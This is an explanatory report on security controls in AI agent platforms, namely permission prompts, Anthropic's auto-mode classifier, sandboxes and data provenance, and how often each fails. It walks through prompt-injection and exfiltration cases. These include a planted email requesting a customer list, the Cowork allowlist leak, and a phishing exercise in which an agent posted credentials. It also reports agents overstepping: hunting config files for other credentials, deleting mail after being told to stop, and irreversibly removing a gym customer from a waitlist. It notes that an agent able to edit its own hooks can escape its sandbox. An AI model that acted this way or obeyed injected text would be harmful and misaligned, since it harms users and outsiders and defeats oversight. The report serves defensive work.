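# Security and isolation in AI agent platforms under market competition

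## AI agent platforms and their three security controls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). An agent platform is the product that runs the agent, connects it to data and outside services, and sets its default limits. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that "agent" has no settled definition, but gives a similar working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. Because an agent can act through its tools, its mistakes can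 include deleting a folder or sending money, as well as giving a bad answer as a chatbot might.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The platform sends it the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model outputs either prose or a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

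A small firm might use an invoice assistant that reads its email, finds invoices in a shared drive and sends payments through its bank. Paying a routine bill might take four tool calls: searching the inbox, opening the matching file, looking up the supplier and submitting the payment. Each call passes through ordinary software, which can refuse it. The results return to the model as text, so whoever wrote that text could influence the next call.

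### Who chooses the defaults

Several parties are involved in that loop. A model developer trains the language model. The platform wraps it in a harness and offers the result as a product. Extension publishers, often unconnected to either, write packages of instructions or code that add an ability, such as reading one brand of accounting file. The deployer, here the firm, puts the agent to work, and the user, here the firm's bookkeeper, types the requests. The agent also affects outsiders who haven't agreed to anything, including suppliers waiting for payment, customers whose addresses are in the drive, and anyone who can email the firm.

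One company can fill two of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products from public sources and found that nearly all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Those three developers can adjust both the model and the limits around it. Most other platforms depend on another company's model and control only what surrounds it.

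Platforms choose the defaults, which vary by type of product. At the end of 2025, the cutoff date of the index, some command-line agents asked before editing a file or running a command. Some browser agents asked only at steps such as logging in or paying, and Perplexity's Comet browser acted on its own once it had a request. Platforms where businesses build their own agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and left deployers to add them. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

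Deployers and users can often change a default, but someone who never opens the settings gets whatever the platform picked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) set out a policy under which new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode from August 14, 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Users could switch back and administrators could pin another setting, but anyone who had never chosen a mode got auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

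### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets an agent to follow instructions by planting them in material it reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. For example, someone might email the firm's accounts address with a plausible greeting, followed by a request that any assistant handling the message forward the customer list to a "records verification" address. When the bookkeeper asks for the day's new bills, the assistant opens the message and receives the attacker's request in the same text as the bookkeeper's.

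Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor slips database commands into a web form. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the comparison is misleading. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers could prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text as data, which the database never executes. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

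Developers try to mark the difference with labels that separate the system's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools, and they train the model to rank them in that order. These labels are less reliable than one would hope. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state which label a passage carries. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could not rely on wording. When text in the style of a user was labelled as tool output, the probes still mostly classified it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. Attackers can exploit this confusion by imitating a higher-ranked source,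 a tactic that *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) calls role spoofing.

Confusion about the source is probably only part of the explanation. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) also found a signal of the text's role inside models, and theirs persisted when content and format changed. But reading the signal was not enough to identify which internal change would alter the agent's next action. A model may therefore contain information about where a sentence came from and still act on the sentence.

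How often such attacks work now depends heavily on the model and the attacker. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 percent succeeded with full access and just under 6 percent with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer switched on. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation. Within three weeks, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that it works 80 percent of the time. Blocking every attack in a fixed set does not show that a model can block the new ones a patient attacker may find.

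OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company compares it to scams that target office staff. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a dull, businesslike email about restructuring paperwork. The attack worked half the time in testing. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

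### Three conditions for data theft

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), a stranger can steal data by giving an agent instructions only if three conditions all hold: the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. Loading an image can be enough to meet the third condition, because the image's web address can carry stolen text to the server that receives the request.

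Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, points out that an ordinary inbox meets all three conditions on its own, because it contains mail from strangers, holds confidential information, and can send messages. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite the EchoLeak flaw of 2025, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot leak files. The invoice assistant also has access to the shared drive, so an attack on it could expose even more.

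Willison's conditions apply to data theft, but a fraudulent payment requires fewer. An attacker who gets a false account number into an invoice doesn't need the firm's secrets or a reply, only an agent that reads untrusted text and can make payments. OpenAI covers both cases by looking for a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

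Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent was authorized to make the payments.

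### Harm without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behavior. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, one of Anthropic's agents hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

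An AI agent that oversteps its authority can harm people who never used it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

The invoice assistant could fail in either way. It might pay the same bill twice after a supplier sends a reminder. Or, when a payment hits the daily limit, it might find a director's bank login in the shared drive and use that. A filter for malicious text would not help, because neither case involves any, but a control that blocks the action works whatever the cause.

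### Permission, isolation and data provenance

A permission is a rule or decision on whether an agent may take a given action. The harness applies it after the model proposes the action and before the action runs. Some permissions are standing rules (read any invoice, never delete one), while others require a person or a second model to decide each time. The firm might let the assistant read freely but require the bookkeeper's approval for every payment. Permissions are weak because they depend on how the action is presented. "Pay $1,840 to the printer" looks the same whether the account number is the printer's or a thief's. People who must approve many actions also stop reading closely; Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts.

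Isolation uses software outside the model to separate the agent from files, networks, credentials or other programs. This enclosed environment is called a sandbox, and sandboxes vary in strength. The firm could run its assistant in one that contains the invoice folder but not the payroll, and that can connect only to the mail server, the drive and the bank. These limits hold even when the bookkeeper is tired and the model has been tricked, but they cannot block anything the job requires. Thoughtworks describes a sandbox as a choice about what one is happy for an agent to lose, and warns that data could leave through any web domain on the permitted list.

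Data provenance is a record of where content or code came from, which the platform uses to decide how far to trust it. The invoice assistant, for example, might get an account number from the firm's own supplier register or from an incoming email, and a provenance rule could allow payment only to numbers from the register. David C relays a blunter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes that party's information. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from paying anything once it had opened a stranger's email, and much of its job is opening such email. More precise designs track each piece of data separately. CaMeL, a research system that the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's command into a small restricted program, and the software that runs the program checks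 the origin of each value against a security policy.

The differences show when the same assistant meets four kinds of trouble.

| What happens | Permission | Isolation | Data provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email asks for the customer list | Stops it if new recipients need approval and the approver reads the request | Blocks unknown websites; misses outgoing email, which the job requires | Stops it if the platform traces the recipient's address to the stranger |
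| A forged invoice carries a thief's account number | Stops it if the approver checks the number | Misses it, because the bank connection is open | Stops it, because the number is not from the supplier register |
| The assistant pays a genuine bill twice | Stops it if a rule or a person notices the repeat | Misses it | Misses it, because every value is genuine |
| The assistant uses a director's login to get past a limit | Stops it if the rules cover credentials | Stops it if the login is out of reach | Will probably miss it, because the login is the firm's own data |

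Permission can help in every row, but only if somebody foresaw the case or is paying attention. Provenance is strongest against forgery, but even there it fails if a criminal has altered the supplier register. All three controls limit the consequences when the model is fooled, but they don't make it harder to fool. OpenAI compares this to a shop capping the refunds a clerk may give. A daily cap on payments, set at the bank where the assistant can't change it, would limit the loss from both the forged invoice and the double payment.

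These controls can make a platform's product worse. Approvals interrupt the user, isolation removes functions, and provenance takes engineering work and makes the agent refuse some legitimate tasks. The losses that the controls are meant to prevent fall mostly on others, such as the firm that paid the thief or the gym customer who lost a place in the queue. OpenAI already offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outbound network requests, the third of Willison's conditions, but users have to turn it on. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running page of Willison's blog, quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and concedes that it removes some functionality. Making the mode optional may be a sensible judgment about what most users need, but it may also be what one would expect from a company whose users can leave for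 a less restrictive rival. When does a firm that competes for users adopt controls that make its product less convenient?

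## Permissions and who approves an agent's actions

Users notice permissions more than other controls because each approval request stops the work until somebody answers it. A platform that requests approval less often will seem faster. Whether it is also less safe depends on how well people judge the requests, and in tests so far they have mostly judged them badly.

### What a permission decides

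Authentication establishes who is making a request. When the invoice assistant logs in to the firm's bank, the bank confirms that the request comes from the firm's account, but not that anyone there wanted this payment. A capability is something the software can do. The bank connection might be able to send any amount to any account, even though the assistant only needs to pay suppliers. Permission determines which of these actions the assistant is allowed to take. Informed consent also requires the bookkeeper who clicks "approve" to understand what will happen as a result.

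Users often approve permissions on agent platforms without understanding what they allow. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, give the example of a user who lets an agent search a sales folder and, tired of the prompts, picks "Always Allow". The permission covers the search tool wherever it searches, so the agent can later search the user's whole home directory without asking, even though the user was thinking only of the sales folder.

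A written instruction is weaker still, because nothing outside the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Developers often write such instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in these files with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6 percent of the rules, and a check by human readers suggested that the true share was much lower. For instance, the rule "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which no permission pattern inspects.

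An agent can also go beyond its task while staying within its permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and found that it had changed others as well.

### The designs in use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent was running, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written policies. Many combined these.

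Asking the user to approve each action is the simplest design, but products differ in which actions need approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares the built-in file tools of six coding agents. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot asked before writing to a file in the current project, whereas Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Cursor also allowed changes outside the project. Even one company's products can differ. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action subject to permission and offered no way to grant it in advance. In agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT controls.

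If a user approves a kind of action for a session, the agent can repeat it without asking again until the session ends. A standing allow rule extends that approval to later sessions. Many permission rules match the text of a command, which is a poor guide to its effect. For example, blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop the agent from deleting files with a Python program. If a rule allows Python, the agent can do anything a Python program can do.

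Many users write such rules anyway. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent.

In bypass mode, the agent acts without asking for permission. Anthropic named the setting "dangerously skip permissions", and developers often call it YOLO mode. Despite the warning in the name, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users have either used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

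The newest design uses a classifier to approve actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In the spring, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but that soon changed. After the August change on individual and team plans, Anthropic extended auto mode to the remaining plans, and by November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started with manual approval.

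### How Anthropic's classifier works

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, on the reasoning that developers can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used auto mode as a baseline for a rival approval method, notes the same exemption. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules it recognizes as permitting arbitrary code, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The classifier checks what remains, including shell commands, web requests, connectors and changes outside the project.

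It works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons through the same material step by step and either confirms the block or lifts it. Only flagged actions need this slower reasoning, which uses more compute.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have written them. The remaining input often doesn't show where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier often can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

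More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and pushing changes without review. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for both stages. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of benign actions, while the full pipeline blocked 0.4 percent.

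The improvement also let more dangerous actions through, because the second stage can lift a block but never add one. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent overreached, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full pipeline missed 17 percent. That 17 percent is about nine actions, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

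In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

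### What passes per 1,000 dangerous commands

Few people seem to review every action carefully. In August, Anthropic described a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Once in each session, a research vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of them.

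Converted to a common scale, the results look like this:

| Who approves | Pass per 1,000 dangerous commands | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for each action | 864 | 910 of 1,053 testers approved |
| The user, early in a session | About 830 | Testers blocked about 17 percent |
| The user, after 50 or more prompts | About 950 | Testers blocked about 5 percent |
| A session approval or standing allow rule | All that the approval covers | The user gets no further prompt |
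| Nobody (bypass mode) | 1,000 | No permission check takes place |
| The classifier | 110 | It missed 116 of 1,053 |
| The classifier and the user, if both must agree | 104 | Both missed 110 of 1,053 |

The last row follows from Anthropic's result that the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Adding a typical tester to the classifier would therefore have stopped about six more commands in every 1,000, but would also have brought back all the prompts.

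In practice, people use a mix of these designs. If a quarter of dangerous commands arose in bypass mode, and users reviewed the rest by hand and approved them at the same rate as the testers, about 898 in 1,000 would pass. Auto mode has to beat a baseline like this, which is very low because it stops only about 102 in 1,000.

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. At the March rate, about 170 in 1,000 real overreaching actions would get past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a pilot with synthetic attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points. In that pilot, the number that got through fell from 120 to 70 per 1,000 after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Because the commands differed between tests, these figures don't show how much the classifier improved between March and August.

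### Limits of the vendor's evidence

Anthropic designed this comparison and sells the product that performed best in it. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have cared mainly about finishing the task. Developers might read commands more closely when their own files are at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers stopped harmless ones.

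The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial stakes, because those were the same at the start and at the end. It is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked faster.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An advantage of this comparison is that it uses real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed in experience or in the tasks they gave the agent. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

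Anthropic is open about its commercial motive for auto mode. Among team and enterprise customers who adopted it, its users shipped about 25 percent more pull requests, and Anthropic presents it as a way to let its newest models run for hours. The figure is weak evidence that auto mode raises output, because productive developers may have switched first and pull requests vary widely in value. Anthropic's use of the figure is still good evidence that it thinks higher output appeals to customers. On the plans where auto mode became the default in August, the company also stopped charging for the tokens the classifier uses, so it now pays for this control itself.

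A firm under competition adopted a security control and gave it away, but this control made the product faster. This is weak evidence that the same firm would adopt a control that only slowed the product down.

### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, which used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. According to Yan's summary, automated permission systems missed some escalations. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own misses.

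*Ajar* (2026) tested tool calls that the user appeared to have requested. When the researchers put an instruction for a particular call into the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is partly by design, because the user's messages authorize the agent's actions. But a user who pastes an email into the chat and asks the agent to deal with it also adds a stranger's words to the text that the classifier checks for authorization. Anthropic's August announcement describes one limit on this, "hard denies", which are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier is meant to refuse even when the user requests them.

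Auto mode did worst in a test by Li and colleagues. They collected 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, containing 1,435 tool calls, and counted 291 in which the agent went beyond the scope the user had approved. When they replayed the sessions through auto mode, it caught six of the 291, or 2.1 percent. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation.

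This 2.1 percent is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 89. Li and colleagues counted any step outside the approved scope, including many the user might have welcomed, while Anthropic tested commands that nobody would want. The researchers also defined scope in terms of their own permission system, ConLeash, which unsurprisingly did much better and caught 278. They acknowledge that auto mode was built to judge whether an action is inherently risky, not to remember what the user agreed to earlier. Still, a user who reads "an automated check reviews your actions" could easily assume it does both.

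### Prompts that attention cannot fix

Some approval prompts don't give even a careful user enough information to judge an action. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or were shown to be capable of it. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, which may overlap with those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in a script that may be hundreds of lines long.

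In 40 percent of the reported cases where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover their files. These reports cannot show how often agents cause damage, because people post about disasters and nobody counts the uneventful sessions. They also do not show that manual approval would have prevented the 80 cases.

Zhong and colleagues propose that users approve an agent's actions after they happen. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer, shows both the agent and the user which files have changed, and makes the changes permanent only when the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user reviews the actual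 effects once instead of repeatedly guessing what commands will do. For files, this seems clearly better than approval in advance, but it does not help the invoice assistant much, because YoloFS cannot reverse a completed bank transfer. It also still requires the user's approval before an agent reads a secret, since that cannot be undone either.

### Do users prefer fewer controls?

Judged by their clicks alone, users seem to want fewer permission prompts. Bypass mode is optional, and the share of users with allow rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company guided only by those clicks would ask for approval less often and allow more actions.

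Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This is the most quoted figure, but it is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39 percent of plans that users reject, which suggests that users can be selective. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which may have nothing to do with security.

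Users' accounts of how they approve permission requests point to fatigue and haste. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Another, with three hours to deliver, described reading nothing and shipping the result once it worked. That choice reflects the deadline, and probably the person who set it, more than any view about how much control an agent should have.

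The respondents were volunteers from the researchers' networks and social media who described their own behavior, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than reported. Even so, 56 percent wanted finer control over permissions or resources, which suggests they did not simply want fewer controls, and 22 percent refused to give blanket permission.

People also supervise agents better when the prompts are clearer. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who approved each action blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as a $25 airport lounge pass, and had no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers saw shell commands in the middle of a coding task.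 The actions and the people also differed, so the gap has several possible causes, but it is hard to explain by a general preference for letting agents act freely.

Yan tested two alternatives to approving every action. In one, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. It correctly referred all seven overreaching actions, but the 44 participants approved 46 percent of those requests. Anthropic's classifier avoids this failure by blocking the action and having the agent look for another approach, asking the user only as a last resort.

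In the other group, 35 participants wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. The difference from the group with a model reviewer was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers blocked so little because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a participant had personally approved 133. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so that feeling was no guide to how well the design protected them. The study used a scripted day, put no real money at risk and offered only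 four broad categories, so the result is a reason for caution about this kind of rule but shouldn't count against user-written rules in general.

Narrower permissions look more promising, although there is little evidence so far. Li and colleagues had 16 people try two interfaces. One offered the usual choice between allowing a tool once and allowing it always, while the other offered limited permissions, such as letting the agent search only one folder. Before the trial, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46 percent of decisions with the limited options, compared with 13 percent under the usual interface, and 15 preferred the new design. All 16 said they would trust it over auto mode if the two disagreed. However, the researchers were testing their own system on a small group recruited partly through university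 mailing lists, so some participants may have been polite. Working out the scope of an action also took nearly five seconds per tool call, although they expect that preparing and storing the results in advance would remove most of the delay.

Taken together, the studies support the claim that users want fewer interruptions, but not that they want less protection, as their clicks may suggest. Many will give up protection when the product offers no other way to reduce interruptions. Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that a platform should not treat repeated approvals as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future. A system that learns from approvals given out of fatigue will approve actions too readily.

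Auto mode removes most prompts but keeps a check, so it offers a test of whether users choose bypass mode to avoid interruptions. If they do, the share of sessions that start in bypass mode should have fallen sharply after August 14. If a quarter of sessions still start there, the argument that users just want the agent to get on with the task will be much stronger. Some of those users may be relying on a sandbox, though. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention to prompts because they ran the agent in a sandbox, where they thought a bad command could do little harm.

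## Sandboxes and what isolation takes away from a product

Whether those practitioners could safely relax depends on what their sandboxes blocked. An agent confined to its working folder may still be able to send a company's source code to a stranger, and cutting off its network access doesn't stop it from ruining the files in that folder.

Isolation can stop an attack even when the user passes on the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and got them to run it in Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Checking what the user wanted would not have helped, because the request came from the user. Either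 blocking unknown addresses or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

### What isolation separates

Isolation can apply to computation, files, the network and credentials. Isolating computation keeps the code an agent runs from interfering with other programs on the machine. File isolation limits which folders the agent can read or change, and network isolation limits which servers it can contact. Credential isolation keeps passwords and access keys away from the agent, even while it uses the services they unlock.

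A gap in one restriction can undo the others, which is why Claude Code's sandbox restricts both files and the network, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any keys it found. If only the network were restricted, the agent could escape the sandbox by changing files, then use the network anyway.

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds) says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials inside, which gives "a false sense of security". If the invoice assistant ran in such a machine, it couldn't damage the bookkeeper's laptop, but it could still send the customer list anywhere and log in to the bank.

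### How the boundaries work

A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes, but usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to hardware, files and the network. This makes a container lightweight, but a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape the container. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat product in containers on its own servers, using a tool called gVisor that adds a layer between the program and the kernel. Files in the container disappear when the session ends.

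A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An attacker who takes full control inside it still has to break the hypervisor, the software that divides up the real hardware, to get out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user selected but not the rest of the disk.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is lighter than either. It applies restrictions that the operating system already offers (Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap on Linux) to each command and any program the command starts. By default, these programs can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access until somebody allows it.

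A network allowlist lists the servers an agent may contact. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands cannot reach the internet directly. Their requests go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each address and prompts the user about new ones.

An allowlist can permit much more than its author intended. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside party then reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain an attacker's Anthropic key and instructions to use it to upload the user's other files. The proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the address was approved. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address.

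Credential injection lets an agent use a key without holding it. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which adds the real key and forwards the request. Claude Code on the web connects to the code-hosting site GitHub this way. The agent has a limited credential that identifies it to the proxy, and the proxy checks details such as which branch of the code the agent is changing before it attaches the real credential. If the invoice assistant paid through such a proxy, a hijacker could still request a payment but couldn't steal the key and log in to the bank from elsewhere.

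### Limits that a program can ignore

Some limits work only if the program follows them. For example, many programs read a setting that tells them to send their traffic through a proxy, but a program that ignores the setting can connect directly unless the operating system blocks every other route.

This matters for agents because they constantly write and run new code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a harness can inspect a command before it runs but loses control once the command starts another program. Operating system limits cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

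NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, trusted places.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its workspace.
- Block it from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are.

The third control is needed because configuration files can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit these files can therefore use a hook to run commands outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would let users approve some exceptions to the first two controls, but wants people to make any configuration changes by hand.

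NVIDIA recommends virtual machines, credential injection and limits on reading outside the workspace, but does not list them as mandatory. The first mandatory control on its list would have stopped the phishing exercise, but the Cowork flaw shows how data can leave through an approved address. Credential injection seems worth treating as mandatory too for an agent with access to valuable keys.

The taxonomy by georgebuilds, first published in March 2026, covers 26 products and scores seven layers, which are the four kinds of isolation above plus resource limits, control over actions, and logging. It grades the strength of each limit from 0 to 4. A limit scores 1 if the program can ignore it, 2 if other software enforces it, 3 if the kernel enforces it in a way the program can't undo, and 4 if the thing being protected isn't in the sandbox, as when there is no network device.

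| Product | Computation | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, a cloud sandbox | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| nono, a local sandbox tool | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The taxonomy counts a product as addressing data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials, as TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains. E2B and Claude Code both fall short on credentials. No product is strong on every layer, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer.

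These scores are better for finding gaps than for ranking products. The TechRadar piece, by the chief executive of Coder, a vendor in this market, notes that nearly all the scores come from reading documentation, not from testing. A high score can also apply to only part of a product. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while its file tools, hooks and local connectors run directly on the user's machine. Putting all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine would restrict those too. Adding up the best scores of two products could hide the same kind of gap.

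### Computing, set-up and lost function

Isolation can slow a product down, take work to set up, or limit what it can do. Anthropic compares the speed of its own designs without giving figures: Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, a container has to start, and a virtual machine has to boot fully. The delay should matter most for agents that open a new sandbox for every small task, and hardly at all for an agent that works in the same one for hours.

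Reliability was a more serious problem for Claude Cowork. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts that code. But in the original design, no program outside the machine had the authority to grant an exception, an advantage the new design may lack.

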